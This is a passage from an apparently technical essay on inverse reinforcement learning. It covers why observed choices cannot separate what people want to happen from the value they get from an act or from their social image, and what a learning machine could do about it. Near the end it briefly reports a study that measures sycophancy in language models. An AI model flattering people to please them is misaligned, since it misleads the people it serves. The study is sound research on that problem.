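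The problem gets worse as $p$ shrinks. At $p = 0.1$, an observer who misjudges the act value by 0.1 misjudges the outcome gain by 1. In an election where a vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the result, the same error changes the estimated outcome gain by a million. If the vote is public, social image adds a third term, and the observer knows only the sum of the three.

### The same gap in inverse reinforcement learning

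In inverse reinforcement learning, outcome value comes from the states an action leads to, and act value comes from the action itself. Behaviour depends only on their sum, $Q(s,a)$, so recovering that sum for each action doesn't show how much of it is outcome value and how much is act value.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much this leaves open. They consider a person who follows a form of the logit rule, and an observer who knows exactly how often she takes each action in each state. He can pick any values $v(s)$ he likes for the states, and exactly one reward function will combine with them to produce the observed behaviour:

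$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log P(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') + v(s)$$

To apply this to Ana's meeting, set $\beta = 1$, ignore discounting, and subtract the formula for a no from the formula for a yes. The last term cancels. A yes raises the chance of the donation by 0.1, which leaves

$$r(\text{yes}) - r(\text{no}) = 0.8 - 0.1\,[\,v(\text{charity has it}) - v(\text{committee has it})\,]$$

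If the observer sets the bracket to −2, the act value is 1, which describes Ana. If he sets it to 8, the act value is 0, which describes Felix.

The observer cannot recover every reward because there are more rewards than independent choice frequencies. With ten states and three actions, he has 30 rewards to find. The three frequencies in each state must add up to 1, so they give him only 20 independent numbers. This leaves ten numbers undetermined, one for each state.

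When choices can't separate the two aims, learning algorithms rely on assumptions, and two common assumptions lead to opposite conclusions about Ana. Many maximum-entropy methods, as Cao and colleagues point out, tacitly treat the person as myopic, which amounts to giving all future states the same value. That sets the bracket to 0 and attributes the whole 0.8 to the act, so Ana doesn't care where the money goes. Methods that attach rewards only to states, such as Ramachandran and Amir's, set the left-hand side to 0. The donation is then worth 8 to her, which implies that she badly wants the charity to have the money.

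A states-only reward won't fit every pattern of behaviour. Cao and colleagues give the exact condition under which one does, and it usually involves more equations than unknowns, so a learner could tell from a poor fit that something about the actions matters. Ana's meetings at a single $p$ supply just one equation, which always has a solution. Where no states-only reward fits, Cao and colleagues suggest that a learner could choose the state values that make the reward depend as little as possible on the action. That is a sensible way to choose among equally good fits in a maze, but at a single $p$ a learner using it will always mistake Ana for Felix.

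### Two environments, if the reward is the same in both

Cao and colleagues also show how to resolve this ambiguity. Each environment leaves the observer with a family of rewards that fit the choices he sees. If he watches two people with the same reward function in sufficiently different environments, the true reward must belong to both families, and the rewards common to both differ only by a constant. In Ana's case, the two equations that gave the observer her $D$ and $e$ describe these families. The theorem extends that method to long sequences of decisions with many possible results.

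Two different discount factors can also be enough, because $\gamma$ shrinks the outcome gain just as $p$ does. Suppose the money goes out a year after the vote, and two members, each deciding alone, both have Ana's $D$ and $e$. One counts next year's results at 90 per cent of their value and the other at 50 per cent. The patient member votes yes 31 per cent of the time and the impatient one 50 per cent, and the observer can solve for $D$ and $e$ from these rates. But he has to know each member's discount factor, and that both members have the same $D$ and $e$.

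The theorem requires the two people to "face the same reward function". This is reasonable for a driver's dislike of traffic, which stays the same from one city to the next. Act value is less stable across settings, because an act can mean something different in another setting.

Suppose Ana wants the charity to have the money, with $D = 2$. In an ordinary committee vote, she feels good about supporting a charity, and $e = 0.6$. When she decides alone, a yes feels instead like giving away other people's money on her own authority, and $e = -3$. Her log-odds are $0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8$ in the committee and $2 - 3 = -1$ alone. The observer inferred $D = -2$ from these same log-odds, so he'll conclude that she wants to keep the money even though she wants to give it away.

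If the act value is $e_1$ at $p_1$ and $e_2$ at $p_2$, his error is

$$\text{estimated } D - \text{true } D = \frac{e_1 - e_2}{p_1 - p_2}$$

which here is $-3.6/0.9 = -4$. Cao and colleagues' theorem allows for the possibility that no single reward fits both environments, and a learner that found this would know the assumption had failed. With two options and two values of $p$, though, some pair of values always fits, so the observer gets no warning. Adding more settings doesn't help if the act value is free to change in each, since every new setting brings one more equation and one more unknown.

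### Taking a reward somewhere else

When several reward functions fit the observed choices, it doesn't matter for some purposes which one a learner picks. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that logit behaviour determines a reward function up to two kinds of change. *Potential shaping* adds a bonus for arriving in a state and subtracts it on leaving. *Redistribution* moves reward between an action's possible results without changing the action's expected reward.

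Trading outcome gain against act value is a case of redistribution. Suppose the donation needs every member's vote, so it never passes without Ana's, and the others all vote yes one time in ten:

| What happens | Chance | Value to Ana | Value to Felix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes yes, charity gets the money | 10% | −1 | 8 |
| Votes yes, committee keeps it | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| *Expected value of a yes* | | *0.8* | *0.8* |
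| Votes no, committee keeps it | 100% | 0 | 0 |

This ambiguity does no harm as long as a machine uses the learned reward in the same environment, because all the rewards that fit the observed choices rank every way of behaving in the same order. A machine that casts Ana's vote in the same committee can attribute Felix's aims to her and still vote as she would want.

Skalse and Abate find no such guarantee once the environment changes. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where a small distance means a machine would lose little by pursuing one instead of the other. If the discount factor changes, or if the probabilities of any action's results change even slightly, some of the reward functions that fit the old behaviour are a distance of 1 apart.

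It is surprising that a slight change could do so much, but Ana's case shows how. If the observer knows that her log-odds are $L$ at $p$, then at another probability $p'$ they are

$$L' = L + (p' - p)\,D$$

Moving from $p = 0.1$ to $p' = 0.11$ barely changes the log-odds for Felix (0.8 to 0.88) or Ana (0.8 to 0.78). But someone with $D = -100$ and $e = 10.8$ also fits the original votes, and her log-odds drop to −0.2, so she now votes "no" more often than "yes". The theorem concerns the worst case among all rewards that fit, including extreme ones like hers. An observer who can rule out extreme values of $D$ can still predict votes well after small changes in $p$. For the change from 0.1 to 1, even the difference between Ana and Felix is enough to make predictions unreliable.

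### When the theory of choice is wrong

Skalse and Abate also ask which mistakes a learner can make about how people choose and still infer their preferences correctly. A learner that assumes the logit rule can be wrong about $\beta$ and still rank every course of action correctly, but any other mistake can make the ranking wrong. It can still identify the best actions as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often.

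How much this helps with expressive motives depends on how "best" is defined. If it means the highest total reward, including the value Ana gets from the act itself, she satisfies the condition, and the learner only has to separate the act's value from the outcome's. If it means the best outcome, she fails the condition at $p = 0.1$, because she usually votes for the result she doesn't want. A learner that assumes $e = 0$ therefore can't count on having only slightly misjudged how noisy her choices are.

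Skalse and Abate show that even mild errors about how actions lead to results can produce very large errors in the inferred reward, and a learner could make such an error about $p$. In a simple vote, the resulting error can be smaller than their general result suggests. Suppose that Ana, who again has $D = -2$ and $e = 1$, believes her committee vote decides three times in ten, while the observer thinks it decides one time in ten. If he compared her committee vote with the votes she casts alone, he'd estimate that $D$ is about −1.6 and $e$ about 0.6, so he'd get both signs right.

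Low stakes also make preferences hard to infer, because members who want opposite outcomes vote almost identically. Skalse and Abate prove that if behaviour varies continuously with the reward, very different rewards can produce almost identical behaviour. At $p = 0.001$, a member with $D = 2$ and no act value votes yes 50.05 per cent of the time, and one with $D = -2$ does so 49.95 per cent of the time. An observer would need about four million votes from a member to distinguish that member's rate from 50 per cent by two standard errors. An act value of 0.01, too small to notice in any other way, would be five times as large as the outcome gain.

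### Preferences and mistakes

All these results rely on some rule for getting from preferences to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner could infer without one. They model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, the process, biases included, that turns what she wants into what she does. Without limits on the planner, any reward function fits any behaviour, since the planner might ignore the reward.

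When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward, and show that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. In one, the person wants nothing and just does what she does. In another, she gets a reward of 1 for whatever action she takes, and takes it for that reason. Each of these programs contains only a description of her behaviour plus a line or two, and the true explanation can't be much shorter because it must also contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour. The true explanation also has an equally simple rival, in which she wants the opposite of everything she really wants and always picks what she likes least.

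An explanation that assumes a person is rewarded for each action she takes treats everything she does as expressive. Critics of expressive theories complain that theorists can add a taste for whatever act needs explaining. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, a general preference for simple theories won't stop them from doing so.

They prove that the absurd explanations are among the simplest in any reasonable programming language, but they argue only informally that the true one is more complicated. They point out that a full account of someone's biases would have to contain a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what she'll pay for chocolate more than what she'll pay for wine. That seems plausible, and they label it a conjecture.

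Their distinction raises a question about Ana that varying $p$ can't settle. Suppose the observer has watched her at several values of $p$ and knows that $e = 1$. If she values voting for a charity, the 1 belongs to her reward function. If she has a habit of saying yes that she would be glad to lose, the 1 belongs to her planner. Both explanations predict the same votes at every $p$, and so does a third, that the yes button is easier to reach. The observer has measured $e$ correctly but still doesn't know whether it is something Ana wants. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that watching a person in more environments doesn't necessarily remove this kind of ambiguity.

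The theorem applies to a learner that assumes nothing except simplicity, while any learner that uses the logit rule has already excluded the absurd planners. Armstrong and Mindermann say the theorem doesn't show that inferring preferences is hopeless. They hope that a few modest assumptions about planners and rewards will let a learner work out the rest from enough data.

### People who know that others are watching

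So far, the people observed weren't trying to hide anything, and the observer still had too little information about them. People who care what he concludes may act in ways that give him even less.

The extreme case is pooling, where everyone makes the same choice, as when both generous and selfish people gave at a cost under €10 in Bénabou and colleagues' example. If people choose with some noise, they don't pool completely, but the observer learns much less from each choice. Take two members who decide alone, one with $D = 2$ and the other with $D = -2$, neither with any act value. In secret they vote yes 88 and 12 per cent of the time, so a single yes multiplies the odds that the voter is the supporter by 7.4. If a public vote adds $m = 5$ for both, the rates rise to 99.9 and 95.3 per cent, and the observer needs about 42 yes votes to shift the odds as much. A public no would be strong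 evidence that the voter is the opponent, but the observer will seldom see one.

An observer could at least correct for an $m$ that is the same for everybody. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study the harder case in which people differ in two ways. Each person has a *natural action*, which she would take if nobody drew conclusions from it, and a *gaming ability*, which is how easily she can do more than that. It is hard to tell a person who can pretend easily from one who cares strongly about her image, since both tend to exaggerate. As the incentives to look good grow, behaviour reveals more about people's gaming ability and less about their natural actions.

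When more is at stake for people's image, observers can learn less about their generosity from their gifts. Suppose, as a simplified example, that what people would give to a charity without concern for their image has a standard deviation of €10, and that this concern adds an independent amount with a standard deviation of €5. Natural generosity then accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in gifts. If the stakes double and everyone's added amount doubles with them, the share falls to 50 per cent, and if they double again it falls to 20 per cent. Observers who understood this would give less credit for a large gift, which would weaken the incentive to exaggerate, so the share would fall more slowly than in this example.

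Frankel and Kartik's result matters only as much as people differ in this respect. Henry and Sonntag's measurements suggest they differ a great deal.

Frankel and Kartik also find that showing people's actions to more observers can leave the existing observers worse informed. For example, a charity might use its donors' gifts to judge how much they care about its work. If it starts publishing their names, some will give more to impress their employers, and the charity will be less able to judge from the gifts who cares.

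Averaging across people cancels out individual differences in vanity, but not changes in how much people care about image on average. Ali and Bénabou (2020), in *Image versus Information*, model an authority that decides how visible people's contributions to a public good should be, observes how much they contribute, and then sets a policy such as a law or a subsidy. Each person acts on how much she cares, her private view of how valuable the good is, and her wish to appear public-spirited. Making contributions visible reduces free riding, but it makes total contributions less informative about what the society values. If contributions rise after the authority publishes them, the public may have come to value the good more, or may just have become more worried about looking mean.

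The authority must therefore trade off good behaviour now against good information for later decisions. In a 2016 working paper version, Ali and Bénabou find that it should generally allow more privacy in a society where preferences change quickly, because what it learned before goes out of date. A system that watches people only to learn what they want has no use for the extra contributions, so it has a stronger reason than the authority to prefer private choices.

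### An audience of one

In private, a person still has a view of herself. The observer in Bénabou and colleagues' model can be her later self, so everything that happens in front of an audience, including pooling, can also happen in private. A selfish person might make a small anonymous gift because refusing would force her to admit to herself that she is selfish.

Self-image also interferes with the method of varying $p$. In Bénabou and colleagues' example, half the people are generous, and looking generous instead of selfish is worth €20. Suppose a person wants to look generous to her own later self, providing the benefit costs €50, and her choice takes effect with probability $p$. At $p = 0.1$, saying yes costs only €5 on average, so everyone says yes, and avoiding the thought that she is selfish is worth €10 to her. At $p = 1$, only the generous say yes, so a yes shows that she is generous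 and is worth €20 to her.

Her concern for her self-image hasn't changed, but its contribution has doubled. An observer who assumed that the contribution was constant would overstate her outcome gain by $10/0.9$, or about €11. If the audience were other people, the observer could hide her choice from them at both values of $p$, but he can't hide it from her and can rarely make her forget it outside a thought experiment.

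### What priors add

People judge each other's motives every day without running experiments, and their judgements often agree. A learner with suitable priors might seem able to do the same.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people do this. Since their theorem applies to humans as well as machines, they conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour that people didn't learn from observation alone. A learner with these assumptions could rule out many of the explanations that behaviour leaves open.

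The learner would also be relying heavily on its assumptions. Suppose it starts with independent normal priors for $D$ and $e$, each centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2. It then watches Ana vote at $p = 0.1$ until it knows that her log-odds are exactly 0.8. Its probability that she wants the donation rises from 50 per cent to about 52, and its standard deviation for $D$ falls from 2 to 1.99. A second learner differs only in its prior for $e$, which has a standard deviation of 0.1 because it is confident that expressive motives are tiny. From the same votes, it becomes practically certain that she wants the donation.

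A log-odds of 0.8 is 3.6 standard deviations from the confident learner's prior mean, so the learner has reason to doubt its priors. It could allow for larger act values or for larger outcome gains, but it can't tell which is right from votes at one $p$. Observing many people at that $p$ doesn't help either. If their log-odds have a variance of 4.04, act values and outcome gains may each have a standard deviation of 2, or everyone may have $e = 0$ while outcome gains have a standard deviation of about 20.

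The most direct check on a prior is to use it to predict votes in a setting the learner hasn't seen. The confident learner would expect Ana to vote yes almost every time when she decides alone, and would soon discover its mistake. But this check requires the missing observations at a second $p$, and some reason to think that the act means the same there. Asking Ana is easier, though her answer may have an act value of its own.

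Agreement between human judges is a weaker check, because people who share an assumption will agree even if it is false. Jern and colleagues' experiment showed that people work backwards from decisions to preferences, but this doesn't establish how often they are right about expressive motives. People also don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Miller (1984) in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They cite another in which people disagreed about which choice in a well-known puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

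In everyday life, people also have far more evidence than a list of votes. They hear colleagues talk, see them in many situations and ask them awkward questions. Their success at inferring preferences may owe as much to this variety of evidence as to their priors, so a learner with the same priors but less varied evidence probably wouldn't do as well.

Evidence about how someone reached a decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house that only four tens would beat. The cards make four tens unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and be judging his hand from the cards. Or she may want Bob, have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens, and be calling so that he can enjoy a big win.

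Alice's call fits both accounts, even though the two motives are exact opposites in this hand. If an observer could see that she had worked out the odds from the cards and called because she expected to win, he would know she was after the money. But he would first have to know which part of her thinking was the estimate of the odds, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain. Armstrong and Mindermann add that in practice we would find out by watching Alice when she knew Bob's hand, but that this would involve many normative assumptions.

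### Bounds and local predictions

An observer who can't find a single value for $D$ may still be able to limit its range. Rearranging the model for a secret ballot gives

$$D = \frac{L - e}{p}$$

Suppose he assumes that Ana's act value is between 0 and 2. From her votes at $p = 0.1$, where $L = 0.8$, he can conclude only that $D$ is between −12 and 8. If he had instead seen her votes when she decided alone, where $L = -1$, the same assumption would put $D$ between −3 and −1, so he would know that she wants to keep the money.

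He would need only half of the assumption, that $e$ isn't negative. If she then usually votes no when she decides alone, $D$ must be −1 or lower, because she must have a reason to vote no that outweighs any wish to support the charity. But he has to be right about the sign of $e$, since a member with $D = 1$ and $e = -2$ would cast the same no votes. A yes vote is harder to interpret when the act value also favours yes.

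With observations at both values of $p$, he can calculate how much the act value would have to differ between the two settings to overturn his conclusion. His estimate was $D = -2$. If the act value differs by at most 1 between the committee vote and the decision alone, the error is at most $1/0.9$, so $D$ lies between about −3.1 and −0.9. The sign could be wrong only if the difference was greater than 1.8. In the example where a yes felt like giving away other people's money, the difference was 3.6. He would have to judge from what he knows of the committee whether a difference large enough to reverse the sign is likely.

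Predictions are safest close to the conditions in which he collected the votes. At $p = 0.1$, with the same ballot and the same kind of proposal, he can expect Ana to vote yes 69 per cent of the time whatever her motives are. If he also assumes that $D$ is between −10 and 10, her rate at $p = 0.2$ should be between 45 and 86 per cent. At $p = 1$, where a machine in charge of the committee's bank account would have to act, her rate could be anywhere from less than 0.1 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent under the same assumption.

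## Learning algorithms that allow for both aims

An observer who has only old records of Ana's votes can do little more than put bounds on what she wants. A machine that keeps working with the committee can learn more, because it can note the conditions under which each member votes and sometimes arrange new ones. To learn from these conditions, its algorithm needs separate terms for what a member wants done with the money and what she gets from voting itself.

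### Separate terms, one posterior

The learner can use the equation from Ana's example, with a switch added for the audience:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = pD + e + wm$$

Here $w$ is 1 if a member's colleagues can see how she votes and 0 if they can't. For every vote, the learner records the proposal, the answer, $p$ and $w$. Since the relevant $p$ is the value she believes, the learner should also record what she was told about the voting rule.

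It then gives $D$, $e$ and $m$ a prior each. With a single prior on the total value of a yes vote, the learner couldn't represent someone who likes voting for donations but dislikes making them. It also needs a different $m$ for each kind of audience, since what a yes does for someone's reputation depends on how everyone else votes. Bayes' rule combines the priors with the votes:

$$P(D,e,m \mid \text{votes}) \propto P(D)\,P(e)\,P(m)\prod_i P(\text{vote}_i \mid D,e,m,p_i,w_i)$$

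The result is a *joint* posterior, which assigns a probability to each combination of the three values. Separate ranges for each value would omit how the values depend on each other. For example, given secret votes at $p = 0.1$, raising $D$ by 1 means lowering $e$ by 0.1. A learner that kept only separate ranges could later measure $e$ precisely and still learn nothing about $D$.

A case with only two hypotheses shows how different votes change the posterior. Greta joins the committee, and the learner knows that she has either Ana's motives ($D = -2$, $e = 1$) or Felix's ($D = 8$, $e = 0$). It starts from even odds and watches one secret vote:

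| Greta's vote | Probability with Ana's motives | Probability with Felix's motives | Chance that she has Ana's motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, at $p = 0.1$ | 69% | 69% | 50% |
| No, at $p = 0.1$ | 31% | 31% | 50% |
| Yes, at $p = 1$ | 27% | 99.97% | 21% |
| No, at $p = 1$ | 73% | 0.03% | 99.95% |

Votes at $p = 0.1$ never change the odds. When Greta decides alone, a no vote almost rules out Felix's motives, because someone with those motives would vote no only about once in 3,000 votes. A yes vote is weaker evidence, because someone with Ana's motives still votes yes 27 per cent of the time.

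The 99.95 per cent figure depends on the learner considering only two hypotheses. Someone who mildly wants the donation and mildly enjoys voting for it ($D = 1$, $e = 0.7$) also votes yes 69 per cent of the time at $p = 0.1$, but she votes no 15 per cent of the time when she decides alone. If the learner had included her motives as a third, equally likely hypothesis, it would assign only 83 per cent probability to Ana's motives after a single no. This is a reason to use continuous priors in practice, even though the arithmetic is harder.

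### Whether to act or ask

Suppose the machine takes over the account and has to decide whether to send a donation. Greta doesn't vote on it, so only $D$ counts here. If $q$ is the probability that she has Ana's motives, the expected value to her of sending the money, compared with keeping it, is

$$q \times (-2) + (1-q) \times 8 = 8 - 10q$$

The machine should therefore send the money if $q$ is below 0.8. A learner that acted only on the most probable explanation would keep the money whenever $q$ was above 0.5. At $q = 0.6$ this would be a mistake. Greta probably doesn't want the donation, but she would gain so much from it if she did that sending is worth 2 on average.

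If the machine has seen only votes at $p = 0.1$, then $q$ stays at the value its designer chose, however many of those votes it has seen. The machine sends the money if the designer started from even odds and keeps it if the designer started from 90 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the −2 and the 8 are in the same units, but each is measured relative to the noise in a person's choices. If someone with Felix's record chooses four times as precisely as Ana, his 8 stands for a gain of only 2 on her scale, and at even odds sending and keeping are equally good. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) suggests a way to check. It considers a person with a fixed, unknown reward who faces a series of tasks, each of which adds a known reward. The committee could similarly attach known sums of money to the donation's success. How strongly Greta's votes respond would show how precisely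 she chooses, and so what $D$ is worth in money. Separating $D$ from $e$ would still require a second value of $p$.

The machine could get that by letting Greta decide one donation alone. If the machine starts from even odds, the probability that she votes yes is 0.63, and sending similar donations is then worth 5.88 each. If she votes no, the machine keeps the money, which is worth 0. The average is 3.73, compared with 3 for acting without asking, so her answer is worth 0.73 for each donation it guides.

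The same calculation shows which questions are worth asking:

| Chance that Greta's vote decides | Value of one secret vote, per donation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.73 |

The two zeros have different causes. The vote carries no information at $p = 0.1$, but it carries some at $p = 0$, because someone like Ana votes yes 73 per cent of the time and someone like Felix only 50 per cent. Even so, a single vote of either kind leaves $q$ below 0.8, so the machine would send the money anyway. Many such votes could change the machine's decision.

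Each further question is worth less. After one decisive yes, a second vote is worth 0.31, and after two, a third is worth 0.10. If the time Greta loses on each vote is worth 0.2 per donation, the machine should stop after two. If the machine initially assigns more than 94 per cent probability to one account of Ana's motives, a single question has no value, since neither answer would change what it does.

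The vote should be secret. Suppose being seen to vote yes adds 0.8 to the log-odds of a yes under both hypotheses. If the learner knows $m$, a decisive yes in public leaves a 31 per cent chance that she has Ana's motives, compared with 21 per cent in private. If the learner doesn't know $m$, a public yes is even weaker evidence.

Changing the format of a question doesn't help by itself. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) lists several kinds of feedback that can supplement demonstrations, including corrections, rankings and critiques. But if Greta ranks "donate" above "keep" in a survey that nobody will act on, she chooses with $p$ close to zero, and her ranking may mostly express support.

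Greta's awareness of the learner causes another problem. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that designers should expect people to change their demonstrations to teach a machine what they want. If Greta knows that her votes will guide the next ten donations, she can vote to influence those ten even when her vote can't decide today's. That is an outcome aim, but a learner that enters $p = 0$ for the vote will attribute it to act value. To avoid this mistake, the learner would have to count the effect on later donations as part of the outcome.

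### Waiting and handing back the decision

If Greta will be deciding a donation alone next month, the machine could wait for her vote. If it starts from even odds, waiting is better as long as the delay reduces the donation's value by less than about a fifth.

The machine could also act and see whether Greta objects. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the person demonstrates what to do only after the machine has made a significant mistake. This saves the person effort, but it works only if she speaks up when she disapproves. If Greta feels mean telling a machine to stop giving to charity, her silence is poor evidence that she approves.

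If the machine declines to act, the committee keeps the money, which suits someone like Ana but not someone like Felix, so declining isn't neutral. Handing the decision back to Greta is better. For this donation, doing so is worth 3.73, the same as asking her and following her answer, and the machine learns something for next time.

If nobody can reach her, sending the money still has the higher expected value at even odds. But a machine could reasonably hold back if the payment can't be reversed and the charity can be paid later. It could also hold back if equally sensible priors lead to opposite actions, because it would otherwise be spending her money based on its designer's guess.

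### Existing models of several motives

Researchers have already built models that infer several hidden causes of behaviour together. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) inferred preferences jointly with false beliefs and a tendency to give in to temptation. In one example, a simulated agent on a small grid sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. An agent that discounts the future steeply can prefer the café from a distance and still give in when the doughnuts are close. In a test where the agent ate doughnuts in two episodes and went to the café in a third, the model gave a probability of 0.59 that it preferred the café. A model without this kind of discounting would infer from the same three episodes that the agent preferred doughnuts.

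Human judges who saw similar paths also favoured explanations based on temptation. But the figure of 0.59 depends on the priors, and it rises if the prior probability of random error is lower.

The utility function in this model can depend on actions, so it could include an act value, but in the examples only the restaurants have value. The model's treatment of false beliefs would be useful in Greta's case. In one example, an agent walks towards a closed noodle shop, and the model allows for the possibility that the agent wants noodles and doesn't know the shop is closed. A learner could similarly put a prior on what Greta believes about $p$, though it would then need more data to separate her beliefs from her motives.

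Other models infer how much people care about each other. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) had participants repeatedly choose between two ways of dividing payoffs with another participant, and predict each other's choices. Each payoff was a random whole number from 1 to 5, which gives 625 possible games. The model starts with a prior over how much the chooser cares about her own payoff, the other person's payoff, being behind and being ahead, and updates it after each choice using the logit rule. It outperformed over 15,000 models that sort people into types at predicting participants' guesses about each other. Most choosers put some weight on the other person's payoff, but about nine times as much on their own.

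This model has no expressive term. Stanley and colleagues set aside reputation, self-image and social norms, and chose a game meant to isolate how people value outcomes. But the game doesn't remove act value, since someone can still share simply because she thinks she should. They warn that when a utility function leaves out a motive, the remaining terms absorb it. So some of the weight people seemed to put on the other person's payoff may have been act value. Some may also have been social image, since participants met the same identifiable partner over several rounds.

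Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, come closer to the method of varying $p$. In their model, each agent's reward is its own intrinsic reward plus an altruism weight times the average intrinsic reward of its partners. In a fixed group, several combinations of intrinsic rewards and altruism weights can explain the same behaviour. They prove that observing each agent in two groups is enough to determine its altruism weight exactly, and its intrinsic reward up to a constant, if its partners behave differently enough between the groups. Changing the partners changes what an agent's actions lead to, just as changing the committee's rules changes what Ana's vote leads to.

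They tested this on simulated agents in random games, scaling the errors so that random guessing would give 1. Their best method had an error in altruism of 0.024 with several groups, compared with 0.35 when given the same amount of data from one group. Another of their methods did nearly as well in these games with one group (0.059) as with several (0.040), so the benefit of more groups depends on the method.

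They also simulated a kitchen with three chefs, two of whom work at a time, and used what the learner had inferred to build an AI partner with any chosen level of altruism. Their method produced helpful partners even though all the chefs it had learned from were slightly antisocial. A rival method, which did a poor job of separating the motives, produced partners that sometimes did *more* harm as the designers raised the level of altruism. Greta's machine could fail in the same way, sending more of the money she wanted to keep as it tried harder to please her.

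Altruism in this model is concern for others' rewards, so it counts as an outcome aim. An agent's intrinsic reward may depend on its own action and could include an act value, but the method doesn't separate the act value from the rest of the reward. The method also assumes that agents know each other's rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone, which is more plausible for simulated chefs than for a committee.

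*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents algorithms that learn moral values as well as material ones. Each value is a separate reward, and a person's *value system* is the weights she puts on them. The algorithms learn what each value means in a setting and how much each person weighs it, and the paper tests them in simulations of firefighting and of choosing a route through Shanghai. The paper takes a "consequentialist stance", so the values concern what actions bring about. A designer could add "having supported the charity" as another value, but would still need data that distinguished it from the charity getting the money.

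### Models that include image

A few models of this kind do include social image. The closest match to the term $m$ is in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023), which is about a television game called "Split or Steal". Two players each secretly choose whether to split a pot of money or steal it. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The audience then sees what they chose.

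The model first gives a player weights on three motives, which are money, a dislike of getting more than the other player and a dislike of getting less. It then calculates what an observer would conclude about these motives from each choice, and adds a weight for how much the player cares about each conclusion. The model therefore derives reputation from the game, as in Bénabou and colleagues' theory of giving, instead of using a bonus that the designer attaches to splitting. Inverting the model from one choice gives a joint posterior over all six weights and the player's belief about what the other player will do.

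People who read about such choices made inferences similar to the model's. They thought that a player who split cared more about not looking greedy, and that one who stole cared more about looking like a strong competitor. But Houlihan and colleagues built the model to reproduce people's judgements, and they made up the scenarios, so there were no real motives to check it against. A single choice also can't determine six weights, so most of the detail must come from the prior, which they fitted to people's judgements. Measuring $m$ in actual players would require observing the same people's choices with and without an audience.

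*Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to language and tested it more rigorously. In its scenario, someone recites a poem and asks a listener how it was. The listener may want to give accurate information, to make the poet feel good, and to come across as both honest and kind. The first two are outcome aims, because they concern what the poet comes to believe and feel, while the third concerns the listener's social image.

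The 202 participants read what the listener really thought of the poem and whether she was trying to be informative, kind or both. They picked her reply from eight options, from "It was terrible" to "It was amazing", including negations such as "It wasn't terrible". Yoon and colleagues could separate the goals because they varied how good the poem was. A listener who only wanted to be kind would tend to flatter every poem in the same words, whereas one who wanted to be accurate would change her words with the poem's quality. If she wanted to seem both honest and kind, she would tend to use vague negations, and participants did choose these when the poem was bad and the listener had both goals.

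The model with all three goals explained 97 per cent of the variance in the answers, and a model without the goal of kindness explained 96 per cent. Because the difference was small, Yoon and colleagues also compared the models using *Bayes factors*, which are ratios of how probable the data are under each model, averaged over the prior for its parameters. A flexible model spreads its predictions over many possible results, so it does worse on this measure unless it needs the flexibility to fit the data. The data were more than 50,000 times as probable under the full model as under the next best. However, the participants were choosing words for an imaginary person with stated goals, which is easier to model than a real reply to a friend.

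Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, fitted weights on the same three goals to the answers of language models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini. When they instructed a model to make someone feel good, the fitted weight was high for image and low for accuracy and kindness. They had predicted that this combination would indicate sycophancy. The weights summarize the answers and don't show that a language model cares what anyone thinks of it.

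### Act value is mostly missing

Very little published work seems to give act value its own term in inverse reinforcement learning. The models above either omit it or mix it into some other reward.

The closest approach may be one that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe from machine ethics, which learns general duties from examples of which actions people prefer. It comes closer to act value because it learns principles for action, but it assumes that everyone has the same principles. To tell Ana from Felix, an algorithm would need to let these principles differ from person to person.

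A learning algorithm can also avoid separating the two aims. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes someone who always walks to the grocery shop by way of a park to the north, although a route that starts eastwards is just as quick. When she sets off east, an algorithm that models only efficient routes can't tell whether she is going to the shop or to work. One trained to imitate her usual walk to each destination can infer that she is going to work, without determining whether she likes the park or is following a habit.

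A committee's machine could do the same if it had example votes from people whose wishes about the money were already known. Those examples would be hard to get, because finding out what people want is the original problem, and at $p = 0.1$ they wouldn't help. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also relies on a few known answers. It uses facts that a learner can verify independently, such as logical truths and physical constants, to correct for distorted feedback from groups of evaluators. But no such fact can establish whether Greta wants the charity to have the money.

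### Do the extra terms explain too much?

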